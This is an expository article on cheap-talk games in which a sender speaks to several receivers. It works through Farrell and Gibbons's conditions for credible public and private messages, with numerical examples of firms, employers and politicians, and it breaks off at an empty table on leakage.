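# Cheap talk with several receivers: when a sender informs one audience and not another

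## Why costless claims are sometimes believed

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, nobody can verify it and it binds no one. Cheap talk often reaches more than one listener. Suppose the managers of a firm know how profitable it is and announce that profits are strong. The agencies that rate the firm's bonds hear the announcement, and so does the union that is about to negotiate wages. Whatever the profits are, the managers want the highest rating and the lowest wage demands. If only the agencies were listening, they would have no reason to believe good news, because the managers would report it in any year, and a union listening alone would have no reason to believe bad news for the same reason. It is much less clear what either should believe when both hear the same announcement, and Farrell and Gibbons (1989) built a simple mathematical model in *Cheap Talk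 with Two Audiences* to find out.

Models of cheap talk with several receivers build on earlier work about a single receiver. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course on game theory, traces the subject to Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that costless talk has different effects between parties with common interests and parties with opposed ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the cases in between, and their model became the standard one.

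The sender knows the state of the world, or state, which here is the firm's true profitability. A receiver, or audience, does not know the state, but she hears what the sender says and then chooses an action, such as a rating or a wage demand, that affects them both. (Farrell and Gibbons make the sender a man and the receivers women, which keeps the pronouns apart.) Before hearing the message, the receiver has a prior belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Afterwards she revises that belief and chooses the action she now expects to be best for her.

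Nothing in Farrell and Gibbons's model gives the sender a direct reason to be honest. The model excludes reputation and side-payments that depend on the outcome. The sender cannot commit in advance to a disclosure policy, and the receiver cannot commit to a way of responding. The sender also has no documents to show her. A separate branch of the literature models verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, as the introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains.

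Cheap talk does not affect payoffs directly, but it can affect them through people's responses. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, therefore regard calling such talk worthless as a verbal confusion. A receiver who believes a lie will usually do the wrong thing for herself, and if her interests are close enough to the sender's, her mistake hurts him too.

### Honesty and babbling

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, a company called Rayco must place a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. The demanding job suits a person of high ability, who would find the other job dull and do it badly. In each cell below, Sally's payoff comes first and Rayco's second.

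| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco believes what Sally says, telling the truth gets her 2 if she is able and 1 if she is less able. Lying gets her 0 in either case, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco has no reason to doubt her.

This is an equilibrium: each side's way of behaving is the best reply to the other's, and the receiver's beliefs fit what the sender actually does. It is also a separating equilibrium, meaning one in which the message reveals the true state. Farrell and Gibbons state the general condition for two states. Write U(s, "t") for the sender's payoff when the true state is s and the receiver believes that it is t. A separating equilibrium exists if and only if

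U(s₁, "s₁") ≥ U(s₁, "s₂") and U(s₂, "s₂") ≥ U(s₂, "s₁").

Both inequalities have to hold, and a small change to the example shows why. Suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, so that a less able Sally would now get 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. The other payoffs are unchanged. Sally would now say "my ability is high" whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco still considers high and low ability equally likely, so it offers her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. An able Sally therefore gets 0, even though she would have told the truth. A claim is credible only if the sender would not gain by lying in any state, including those that did not occur.

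Every cheap-talk game, even one where the players' interests align, also has an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything, called a pooling or babbling equilibrium. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says. Then her words make no difference to her, and she may as well say the same thing whatever her ability. But if she does that, Rayco is right to ignore her. The equilibrium must also specify what Rayco believes if Sally says something unexpected. In the cheap-talk lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor has the receiver keep her prior belief in that case too, so the sender gains nothing by surprising her.

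Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in the first Sally game, where Sally has no motive to deceive, because Rayco would have to treat plain English as noise. That seems right, since people start from what words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But people don't always share as much as their incentives permit. In Farrell and Rabin's counterexample, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She gets 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who will choose the task herself. A truthful equilibrium exists, but only if Rayco interprets everything she could say, even "no comment", as naming one of the tasks. In practice she would decline to answer, and Rayco would understand her. So a separating equilibrium shows that the receiver can reasonably believe the sender, but not that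 the sender will choose to speak.

### A disagreement of degree

With two abilities and two jobs, Sally reveals either everything or nothing, at least if she does not randomise. But many disagreements between a speaker and a listener are matters of degree, and the Crawford and Sobel model suits these better. Its most familiar version is as follows.

The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. The sender wants a to equal θ, and his loss is (a − θ)². The receiver wants a to equal θ + b, and her loss is (a − θ − b)². The bias b is the difference between the action she wants and the action he wants her to take, and both of them know it. For example, the sender might be an adviser who knows how serious a threat is, and the receiver a minister who always wants to spend somewhat more on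 it than the adviser thinks right. They agree that a worse threat deserves more money. Many presentations, including the MIT lecture, put the bias on the sender instead, which gives a mirror image of the results below. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) puts it on the receiver, which is more convenient when several receivers have different biases.

Full honesty fails for any positive b. If the minister believed every number she heard, she would respond to a report of m by spending m + b. An adviser who saw θ would then report θ − b and get exactly what he wanted. If she learned to correct for this, he would lower his report further. But she need not stop listening, because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, talk can be meaningful without being precise. If she attends only to a few coarse statements, the lies available to the adviser may all be too large to be worth telling.

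Take the coarsest case. The adviser says "low" when θ is below some cutoff c, and "high" when it is above. After "low", the minister knows only that θ lies somewhere between 0 and c, and her best action is the midpoint of that interval plus her bias. After "high" she does the same for the interval from c to 1. Her two actions are

a(low) = c/2 + b and a(high) = (1 + c)/2 + b.

An adviser who sees a state just below c must prefer the lower action, and one who sees a state just above c must prefer the higher. At c itself he must therefore be indifferent. Since his loss depends only on how far the action falls from the state, c has to lie exactly halfway between the two actions:

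c = ½ × [c/2 + b + (1 + c)/2 + b] = c/2 + 1/4 + b,

which gives

c = 1/2 + 2b.

With no bias, the cutoff is in the middle of the range, and a positive bias raises it. The cutoff has to stay below 1, or there would be no states in which the adviser would say "high", so informative talk requires b to be less than 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. The same formula applies when the minister wants to spend less than the adviser does, but b is negative and the limit is −1/4.

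If b is 1/8, the cutoff is 3/4. The minister spends 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 after "low" and 7/8 + 1/8 = 1 after "high". For an adviser who sees 3/4, both amounts are a quarter away from what he wants. An adviser who sees 0.7 prefers 1/2 and truthfully says "low", while one who sees 0.8 prefers 1 and truthfully says "high".

The adviser and the minister could not simply agree to cut the range at 1/2. The minister would then spend 3/8 on hearing "low" and 7/8 on hearing "high", and an adviser who saw any state below 5/8, such as 0.6, would say "low" because 3/8 is closer to it. A minister who realised this would raise the two amounts to 7/16 and 15/16, which would move the break-even state up to 11/16. The next round would move it to 23/32, and further rounds would bring it closer and closer to 3/4. With a bias of 1/4, the break-even state would instead approach 1, because each round would halve the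 range of states in which the adviser still says "high".

Both parties are better off with the coarse talk than with babbling. When b is 1/8 and the adviser babbles, the minister spends 5/8 regardless, and her expected loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). With two messages, it falls to 7/192 (about 0.036). The adviser's expected loss is hers plus b² in either case, so he gains exactly as much as she does. Wolitzky shows that when losses are quadratic, sender and receiver prefer the same equilibria however large the bias, at least before the sender learns the state.

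An adviser with a smaller bias can communicate finer distinctions. Dean shows that, for any number of messages, each interval is shorter by 4b than the one below it, where b is the bias. So k intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)). This limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At a bias of exactly 1/24, the adviser can use at most three messages, and the intervals run from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 5/6, and from 5/6 to 1. His statements are most precise at the top of the scale, where they go against his temptation to play the threat down.

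Crawford and Sobel proved under much broader assumptions than these that the sender in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gives a counterexample and a repaired proof, and the theorem still holds.

The figure of 1/4 is less general. It is a quarter of the range of possible states, and it applies when states are equally likely and losses are quadratic. If the states come in discrete steps, a sender with a small bias can still be fully honest, because it is no longer possible to misreport the state by a very small amount. Wolitzky considers four states spaced 1/4 apart with a bias of 3/16. The sender would not stay fully honest in this case, since a lie of one step brings the action within 1/16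 of what the sender wants, while the truth leaves it 3/16 away. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would leave the action further from what the sender wants than the truth would, so the sender would stay honest.

The threshold also does not carry over to states with more than one dimension. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing if the seller claims that both goods are excellent. But the seller does not care which one she buys, so he can credibly tell her which is better. In this example, doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

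### Public and private messages

*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends the Crawford and Sobel model to two receivers, with biases b₁ and b₂. The sender wants both receivers' actions to equal the state, and in the quadratic version his loss is the sum of the squared differences between each action and the state. Each receiver cares only about the state and her own action, so one receiver can influence the other's information only by affecting what the sender is willing to say.

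With several receivers, it matters who hears each message. Communication is public when all the receivers hear the same message, and private when the sender gives each receiver a separate message that the others do not hear. Goltsman and Pavlov also study a combined arrangement, in which the sender can send both kinds of message. Farrell and Gibbons ask why weddings are public and letters of recommendation private, and whether a politician should meet liberal and conservative constituents together or separately.

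The firm's managers can privately tell the raters that profits are high and the union that they are low, but in public they have to tell both the same thing. The test of credibility is the same as it was for Sally. The sender must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying in every state, but in public he has to consider how both audiences will react. An announcement of high profits improves the firm's rating but also raises the union's wage demand. Whether the managers would make that announcement falsely in a bad year, or truthfully in a good one, depends on how much each reaction matters to them in that year.

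## How a second audience changes what can be believed

Farrell and Gibbons reduce the managers' problem to four numbers, using a model with two possible states, s₁ and s₂, and two receivers, Q and R. For the firm, s₁ is a bad year and s₂ is a good one. Q is the rating agency's analyst, who chooses a low rating (q₁) or a high one (q₂). R is the union's negotiator, who chooses modest wage demands (r₁) or large ones (r₂). The prior probability of s₁ is π.

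Each receiver wants her action to fit the state. Q gets x₁ from choosing q₁ in s₁, x₂ from choosing q₂ in s₂, and nothing otherwise. R gets y₁ or y₂ in the same way. All four payoffs are positive. The model leaves out receivers who would take the same action whatever they believed, because the sender would not need to consider them.

The sender's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on Q's action and a part that depends on R's. Let v₁ be his gain in s₁ when Q takes the action that is right for s₁ instead of the other one, and let v₂ be his gain in s₂ when she takes the action that is right for s₂. His corresponding gains from R's action are w₁ and w₂.

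| | State s₁ | State s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff if Q takes q₁ | v₁ | 0 |
| Sender's payoff if Q takes q₂ | 0 | v₂ |
| Sender's payoff if R takes r₁ | w₁ | 0 |
| Sender's payoff if R takes r₂ | 0 | w₂ |

Using zeros loses no generality because the sender knows the state when he speaks. He compares outcomes only within one column, and only the difference between them matters to him.

The sender's gains can be negative, unlike the receivers' payoffs. A negative v₁ means that he would prefer Q to choose wrongly in s₁. Suppose a high rating is worth 10 to the managers in a bad year and 20 in a good one, while modest wage demands are worth 20 in a bad year and 10 in a good one. In a bad year the right rating is low, so the managers lose 10 and v₁ is −10. In a good year the right rating is high, so v₂ is 20. The same reasoning for the union gives w₁ = 20 and w₂ = −10.

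### The conditions for honesty

If the sender talks to Q in private and she believes whatever he tells her, the truth gets him v₁ in s₁ and v₂ in s₂, and a lie gets him 0 in either state. He is therefore honest with her if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. (At exactly zero he is indifferent, and may as well tell the truth.) What he tells R makes no difference, because R doesn't hear what he says to Q, neither receiver cares what the other does, and his payoffs from the two add up. Each private conversation is therefore a single-receiver game like Sally's.

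In public he has only one message to send. If both receivers believe it, the truth gets him v₁ + w₁ in s₁ and v₂ + w₂ in s₂, and a lie gets him 0 in either state. So a separating equilibrium exists

- in private with Q if and only if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0;
- in private with R if and only if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0;
- in public if and only if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

Farrell and Gibbons use these conditions to derive their main result, that a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public. This follows because if none of the four numbers is negative, neither sum can be. In public, the sender can lie only by telling both receivers the same lie. He could also tell them that lie separately, so if he would be honest with each in private, he has no reason to lie to both in public.

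A public announcement can be credible even when neither receiver would believe it in private, because the sender's gain from telling one receiver the truth can outweigh the loss from telling the other. The managers would lie to the analyst in a bad year and to the negotiator in a good one, so neither can believe them in private. In public, the truth gets them −10 from the analyst and 20 from the negotiator in a bad year, and 20 from the analyst and −10 from the negotiator in a good one. The total is 10 either way, so they would gain nothing by lying and both receivers can believe the announcement.

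Whether a fully honest equilibrium exists depends only on the sender's payoffs, since neither π nor the receivers' payoffs appear in the conditions. In this model, honesty is no easier to sustain when a mistake would be disastrous for a receiver than when it would be a nuisance. A receiver's stakes and prior belief affect only what she does when she can't rely on what she hears.

### Five cases

The three conditions can combine in five ways. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, chose payoffs for each combination to test the model in a laboratory. They shifted some payoffs to avoid negative numbers, but only the differences in payoff between right and wrong actions matter. Those differences are below, with the number for s₁ first in each pair.

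| Case | v | w | v + w | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (10, 10) | (25, 25) | (35, 35) | Q and R | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (25, 25) | (−15, −15) | (10, 10) | Q only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | (−10, 20) | (20, −10) | (10, 10) | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | (10, 10) | (−15, −15) | (−5, −5) | Q only | No |
| No communication | (−15, −15) | (−20, −20) | (−35, −35) | Neither | No |

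Under full communication, the sender wants both receivers to know the true state, whichever it is, so he has no reason to mislead either of them in any setting.

At the other extreme, under the "no communication" payoffs, the sender always wants both receivers to get it wrong. If they believed him, he would say the opposite of the truth, and if they learned to reverse what he said, he would go back to telling the truth. Talk also fails, as Goltsman and Pavlov explain, when the sender wants each receiver to believe in one particular state whatever the facts are. Suppose that the managers' second listener is a bank instead of a union, and that they always want a high rating from the analyst and a large loan from the bank. With v = (−10, 20) and w = (−10, 20), admitting a bad year in public would lower their payoff by 20. They are tempted to claim a good year to both listeners, so speaking to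 the two together only adds one temptation to the other.

**One-sided discipline.** In both one-sided discipline and subversion, the sender loses 15 whenever R gets it right. The two cases differ only in how much he cares about Q. If Q getting it right is worth 25 to him, a public lie would gain him 15 with R but lose him 25 with Q, so he tells the truth. R can then believe him even though he would like to mislead her, because he can't do so without also misleading Q. If Q getting it right is worth only 10, the same lie leaves him better off, and neither receiver can believe him.

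Farrell and Gibbons illustrate both outcomes with a firm that faces investors and a potential rival. They adapt the example from finance papers in which firms communicate through costly actions instead of talk. Investors could believe the firm if it spoke to them privately, but the rival could not, because the firm would always try to discourage her from entering its market. Suppose the firm knows whether demand is weak (s₁) or strong (s₂), and the rival should enter only if it is strong. Keeping her out is worth 15 to the firm in either state, so its gain from telling her the truth is w = (15, −15). If informing investors correctly is worth 25 to the firm in each state, its total gains from honesty are 40 and 10, and the rival learns the truth from what the firm tells investors. If informing them is worth only 10, the totals are 25 and −5. The firm would then call strong demand weak, so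 investors can't rely on what it says while the rival is listening.

In this example, the firm is tempted to lie only when demand is strong but, as with Sally, temptation in one state is enough. The firm would still understate strong demand even if w₁ were 1,000.

With v fixed at (10, 10), the outcome depends on w. There is full communication if neither w₁ nor w₂ is negative, one-sided discipline if at least one is negative but neither is below −10, and subversion if either is below −10. Farrell and Gibbons accordingly describe one-sided discipline as intermediate between the other two. R can therefore believe the sender in public if he gains only a little from misleading her, but a slight increase that takes this gain past the threshold means that neither R nor Q can believe him in public.

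**Mutual discipline.** This is the most surprising case, since two listeners who could each learn nothing alone both learn everything together. It also makes the heaviest demands on the sender's payoffs. He must want to mislead Q in at least one state. Call that state s₁, so that v₁ is negative. Public honesty then requires w₁ to be positive and at least as large as the temptation. He must want to mislead R in some state too, and since that can't be s₁, it has to be s₂. Public honesty there requires v₂ to be positive and at least as large as that temptation. So he always wants Q to believe s₂ and always wants R to believe s₁, whatever the truth is. (Economists who study contracts call such opposed temptations countervailing incentives.)

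Opposed temptations alone do not make an announcement credible. Suppose a high rating were worth 15 to the managers every year and modest wage demands were worth 10. Then v would be (−15, 15) and w would be (10, −10), and the sums would be −5 and 5. The managers would announce good profits in any year, because the rating would always matter more to them. If the two were worth exactly the same, the managers would be indifferent, and a slight change in either value could lead them to lie. For an announcement to be robustly credible, the managers must care more about wages in a bad year and more about the rating in a good one. Perhaps a large wage rise would threaten the firm's survival in a bad year, while in a good year the firm would want a high rating so that it could borrow cheaply and expand.

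Farrell and Gibbons offer a second example, a politician who addresses liberal and conservative constituents and wants the votes of both. They are right to say only that such a politician may be able to speak credibly in public. A politician who merely counts votes would side with the larger group whatever he privately thought, so nobody should believe him in public either. The example works only if liberal support is worth more to the politician when he really is a liberal, for instance because it would help him more with what he plans to do in office.

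### What the excluded audience loses

Subversion differs from the other cases in which public talk fails because one receiver could have learned the truth in private. If both receivers would act as if the same state were true when they knew nothing, Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell Q the state privately and to pool with R, who learns nothing.

They first consider Q alone. Babbling is always an equilibrium, so Q might in principle ignore the sender even though he would be honest with her. Suppose that she does, and that without information she takes q₁. In s₂ the sender can then tell her that he knows she expects no information from him, but that the state really is s₂, and that he would gain by persuading her of this if it were true and would not if it were false. With v = (10, 10) this claim about his incentives is correct, and Q knows it. To keep ignoring him, Q would have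 to find this speech uninformative, which is hard to believe. Farrell calls an unexpected message of this kind a neologism. The sender also loses nothing by giving up babbling, since he can still get q₁ from her by saying that the state is s₁.

The sender can't credibly make the same claim to R. With w = (−15, −15), he would gain from persuading her that the state is s₂ only if that were false, and she knows this.

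So R falls back on her prior belief. If she chooses r₁ she expects πy₁, and if she chooses r₂ she expects (1 − π)y₂, so she takes whichever action has the larger expected payoff. With full information she would expect to get both amounts added together. Her loss from being in the dark is therefore the smaller of the two,

min{πy₁, (1 − π)y₂}.

In Battaglini and Makarov's subversion game, a correct choice is worth 10 to Q and 15 to R. If the two states are equally likely, the average payoffs are as follows.

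| | Sender | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement, which nobody believes | −2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Private talk, from which only Q learns the state | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Both receivers know the state | −5 | 10 | 15 |

Cheap talk cannot produce the bottom row, because the sender would lie. R does 7.5 worse than a well-informed receiver would, but the private conversation did not cause this loss, since she would know just as little if the sender had to speak in public. Forbidding him to talk to Q privately would lower Q's payoff and his own by 5 each, and R would gain nothing.

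That conclusion would change if the sender cared more about Q. With v = (25, 25), the game has one-sided discipline, and requiring the sender to speak in public would give R the truth without harming Q. Someone who wants to protect R therefore has to know how large the sender's stake in Q is compared with his temptation to mislead R, not just that he is honest with one receiver and not the other.

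R is not deceived, either. She knows the sender's incentives, and she can work out that Q is better informed than she is. The sender talks to Q in both states, so R learns nothing from knowing that they talked. She would learn the state if she could see Q's action before choosing her own, but the model does not allow that.

R's average loss can also be small even when she loses much more in one state. Suppose that s₁ has a probability of 90% and that a correct choice is still worth 15 to R in either state. She always takes r₁, and her expected loss is only 1.5, but she loses the full 15 in the one case in ten when the state is s₂. Now suppose that s₂ is an emergency, and the right action in it is worth 300 to her. She then always takes r₂, since 10% of 300 is more than 90% of 15. She is always prepared for the emergency, but she takes precautions needlessly nine times in ten, for an average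 loss of 13.5. An audience that the sender doesn't inform may therefore do too little or too much, depending on which mistake has the larger expected loss.

One of Farrell and Gibbons's two everyday examples of subversion is a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the candidate will read it. Suppose he would describe a weak candidate frankly to an employer, but only in confidence. Once candidates can read their letters, he praises weak candidates as well as strong ones, so his praise no longer tells the employer anything. Confidentiality restores the employer's information, but the candidate still doesn't learn what the writer thinks of him.

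Their other example is a summit meeting. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, each would be speaking to an audience at home as well as to the other leader, and the temptation to play to that audience could easily reduce the talks to posturing. Behind closed doors the leaders may be frank with each other, while the public learns nothing. The public's loss may not be small, however, or may not be separable from what the leaders do in private. The model does not address this concern, because it assumes that Q's action does not affect R.

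### What the result depends on

That assumption, together with the additive payoffs, allows v₁ and v₂ to describe the sender's relationship with Q without any reference to R. It suits a rating and a wage claim fairly well, but not a committee, where persuading one member may be worth nothing unless another member agrees. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, see a trade-off in Farrell and Gibbons between the flexibility of private messages and the credibility of public ones, and point out that either can outweigh the other because each audience decides independently. In their own model, where a project needs a minimum number of votes, the flexibility is worthless.

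Leaving out reputation matters most for subversion. If the sender expects to deal with R again and she may find out that he misled her, he has more to lose by lying, which in effect raises w₁ and w₂. In the example, raising both from −15 to −10 would be enough to make him honest in public. So subversion found in a single encounter may not occur in a long relationship.

The messages must also be cheap talk, which means that they affect payoffs only through what the audiences believe. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a case that fails this condition. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms could have cut their taxes by switching to LIFO (last in, first out), an accounting method that values the goods a firm sells at the most recent and therefore highest cost. Economists were puzzled that so many firms did not switch. One explanation is that investors read the same accounts, and firms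 wanted them to think that profits were high. The two audiences had opposed effects, as with the analyst and the union, but the report was not cheap talk because a firm's tax bill depends directly on the profit it reports, and not just on what the tax authority believes. Evidence also changes the results. Koessler finds in *Lobbying with two audiences* that when the sender can certify his statements, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion, which the two-state model rules out, becomes possible.

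The restriction to two actions is less important. A rating agency with a middle grade might use it whenever it learned nothing, and Farrell and Gibbons note that this would leave the conditions and the five cases unchanged, though it would complicate which equilibrium the players would prefer. Having more than two states matters more, because the sender can then reveal part of what he knows, and partial honesty in private need not carry over to public communication. With three states, McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, finds cases in which the sender can credibly convey information in private but not in public. Full honesty with both receivers in private still implies full honesty in public, because the argument about the lie he has already turned down works for any number of states.

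The model allows only pure strategies, so nobody randomises. Goltsman and Pavlov report that, under some conditions, a game in the "no communication" case also has mixed equilibria in which public messages convey some information. In one state the sender sometimes reveals the truth and sometimes sends a vague message, and in the other he always sends the vague message. That message leaves one receiver indifferent between her two actions, so she is willing to randomise as well.

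Suppose a high rating is worth 20 to the firm's managers in either year, and modest wage demands are worth 15 in a bad year and 10 in a good one. Then v = (−20, 20), w = (15, −10), and the sums are −5 and 10. Neither receiver could believe the managers in private, and if both believed them in public, the managers would always claim a good year. Now suppose the probability of a good year is 60%. The analyst gives a high rating if a good year is more likely than a bad one, and the negotiator makes large demands only if the probability of a good year is above two thirds.

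In a good year the managers announce it one time in three and are otherwise vague, and in a bad year they are always vague. After a vague statement, good and bad years are equally likely, so the analyst is indifferent about which rating to give and gives a high one half the time, while the negotiator keeps her wage demands modest. In a good year, an announcement gets the managers a high rating, worth 20, but no wage restraint. Vagueness gets them a 50% chance of a high rating, worth 10 on average, and wage restraint worth another 10. Both options are worth 20, so the managers are willing to alternate between them. In a bad year, falsely announcing a good one would get them 20, while vagueness gets them 25 (10 from the chance of a high rating and 15 from wage restraint), so they don't lie.

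A clear announcement of a good year is therefore always true, and it comes 20% of the time. The negotiator does better than she would with no information, but the analyst, on average, does not. Nothing like this can happen with the "no communication" payoffs in the table, because revealing the state to both receivers would give that sender his worst result, so he would never be willing to do it.

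## Choosing a channel and keeping it private

A sender who could speak credibly in public may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons show that his preference depends on what the receivers would do without any information. The prior belief and the receivers' stakes therefore help determine whether he wants to be honest, even though they don't affect whether he can be.

With a single receiver and two actions, the sender has no reason to prefer silence, because being believed gives him an extra option without removing any. The same is true of a public announcement if both receivers would, without information, act as if the same state were true. Farrell and Gibbons call such a game coherent. In an incoherent game, one receiver's uninformed action fits s₁ and the other's fits s₂. Without information, Q takes her first action if the prior probability π of s₁ is above x₂/(x₁ + x₂), and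 R takes hers if π is above y₂/(y₁ + y₂), so the game is incoherent when π lies between these two fractions. Both receivers are rational and share the same belief, and they differ only in which mistake would be worse for them.

### Keeping both candidates

In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee must decide now whether to stay or take a job elsewhere, and would rather leave if the other is getting the promotion. Suppose staying and winning the promotion is worth 3 more to an employee than leaving, and leaving is worth 1 more than staying and losing. An employee then stays if she thinks her chance of promotion is above one in four. If both think the chances are about even, both stay.

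Suppose also that keeping the employee he will promote is worth 10 to the boss and keeping the other is worth 4. If he publicly names the right person, the other leaves and he gets 10. If he names the wrong one, he loses the employee he means to promote and gets only 4, so both candidates could believe a public announcement. But if he says nothing, both stay and he gets 14. His silence lowers each candidate's payoff by 0.5 on average, because half the time she stays for a promotion that goes to someone else.

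This works only because the candidates are so unsure who will be promoted. If both thought the first candidate had a 90% chance, the second would leave unless she heard good news. Silence would then keep only the first candidate, and naming her would do the same. The boss would do better to speak up whenever he meant to promote the second.

Incoherence can also hurt the sender. The firm's managers would get 20 in either year from an honest public announcement, because it would lead to modest wage demands in a bad year and a high rating in a good one. If they stay silent, they get 30 when the uninformed analyst gives a high rating and the uninformed negotiator makes modest demands, but nothing when the rating is low and the demands are large.

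In general, suppose that without information Q would act as if the state were s₁ and R as if it were s₂. In s₁, Q already acts correctly, so honesty corrects only R, and the sender prefers silence only if w₁ is negative. In s₂, honesty corrects only Q, and the sender prefers silence only if v₂ is negative. He therefore never prefers silence under full communication. Under one-sided discipline he may prefer it in one state but not in both, and under mutual discipline he may prefer it in both, as the boss does.

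### Speeches that break a silence

A sender whom Q ignores can get Q to listen with a neologism, an unexpected speech in which he appeals to his own incentives. Farrell and Gibbons argue that the same speech works on two receivers at once if the game is coherent.

Farrell turned the idea into a general test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). The test applies to any equilibrium in which the sender might unexpectedly claim that the state belongs to a certain set. The claim is credible if the states in that set are exactly those in which convincing the receivers would give him more than his equilibrium payoff. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls such a set self-signaling, and calls an equilibrium with no such set neologism-proof.

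In a coherent game with two actions for each receiver, babbling fails this test whenever an honest equilibrium exists, except in exact ties. Honesty passes because an honest sender can already obtain either pair of actions. In the boss's incoherent game, however, silence passes too, because he gets 14 from it and could get at most 10 from any speech.

Silence can also pass the test when it is bad for the sender. If the managers get nothing by staying quiet, then convincing their listeners of a bad year would get them 20 if it were true and 10 if it were false. They would gain either way, so the claim is not credible by Farrell's standard, and neither is a claim that the year was good. Yet all three parties would prefer the honest equilibrium, and in both years the managers gain more from telling the truth than from lying. People with a common language would probably end up being honest here,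 so this result looks more like a defect of the test than a prediction of behavior.

Farrell acknowledges that in some games no equilibrium passes the test. Suppose an able job applicant gets 2 if the employer knows he is able and 1 if she is unsure. A weak applicant gets 2 if she is unsure, 1 if she thinks he is able and 0 if she knows he is weak. If all applicants keep quiet, an able one can credibly speak up, since a weak one would rather leave the employer unsure. But once able applicants speak up, silence reveals weakness, so weak applicants will also claim to be able. The test treats silence as if it still left the employer unsure.

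Even so, neologism-proofness has some predictive value. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that laboratory subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the unexpected message also predicted how senders deviated.

### What a private word implies

So far the channel has been fixed. In a coherent game everyone prefers a channel in which the sender can be honest, so Farrell and Gibbons expect the parties to use one if it exists. In an incoherent game they may disagree. The boss would avoid a public meeting about the promotion but might happily talk to each candidate alone. He would then tell both that the job was theirs, and neither would have reason to believe him. Secrecy doesn't help when the sender wants the same response whatever he knows. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025)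 proves this for a sender who always wants more cooperation, and shows that even a very small difference in how much a message lowers different senders' payoffs can restore some information.

A chair who needs votes has less reason to prefer private talks. In the model of Du and colleagues, the chair learns something about a project, decides whether to propose it and then talks to the members. After proposing it, the chair wants every vote and would privately tell each member whatever was most persuasive. The members know this, so they learn nothing more from private messages than from the proposal itself. With linear payoffs, public talk does strictly better than private talk only if two members each share some of the chair's interests but conflict with each other. The chair can then pick one of them at random and win that member's trust by publicly taking their side.

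Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer from hearing something in private that the sender could have said in public. Suppose that their firm, which faces investors and a potential rival, values informing investors at 10 and keeping the rival out at 15. If the firm announced weak demand publicly but told only investors when demand was strong, the rival would take the lack of an announcement as a sign of strong demand and enter. A firm with strong demand would then get 10, but it could get 15 by falsely announcing weak demand, so nobody should believe the announcement.

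When both receivers can see which channel the sender uses, his choice of channel is itself a public message and must meet the same conditions as any other. The firm can keep the rival uninformed only by meeting investors privately in both states, in which case the choice to meet privately reveals nothing to either receiver. A private meeting that the receivers did not expect might reveal something.

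Farrell and Gibbons note that with only two states, a choice of channel that revealed the state would leave nothing to discuss. McLean therefore adds a choice of forum to the three-state model, and finds that the sender can sometimes do better by letting the choice depend on what he knows. In one example, two equilibria are neologism-proof, but only the one the sender prefers survives a stricter test that also lets him switch forums when he makes an unexpected statement.

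### When the first receiver passes it on

A private conversation may leak. Farrell and Gibbons do not model leaks, so the condition derived here extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose the sender talks to Q alone and, with probability q, Q then tells R what he said. (This q is unrelated to Q's actions q₁ and q₂.) All three know q, and it does not depend on what the sender said. Q doesn't care what R does, so she has no reason to distort the message.

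If both receivers believe what they hear, the sender's payoff in s₁ has three parts. Telling the truth gets him v₁ from Q. With probability q, R hears the truth as well, which gets him w₁. With probability 1 − q, R hears nothing and takes her uninformed action. A lie gets him 0 from Q and 0 from R if it reaches her. If it does not, she takes the same uninformed action as before, so this part cancels. The same holds in s₂, and he is therefore honest with Q if and only if

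v₁ + q·w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + q·w₂ ≥ 0.

This is the condition for private honesty when q = 0 and for public honesty when q = 1. Both expressions change steadily with q, so a sender who would be honest with Q both in private and in public would also be honest at any leakage rate in between.

In Battaglini and Makarov's subversion game, v is (10, 10) and w is (−15, −15), so the sender stays honest if q is at most 2/3. If the two states are equally likely, the average payoffs are as follows.

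| Probability of a leak | Sender | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
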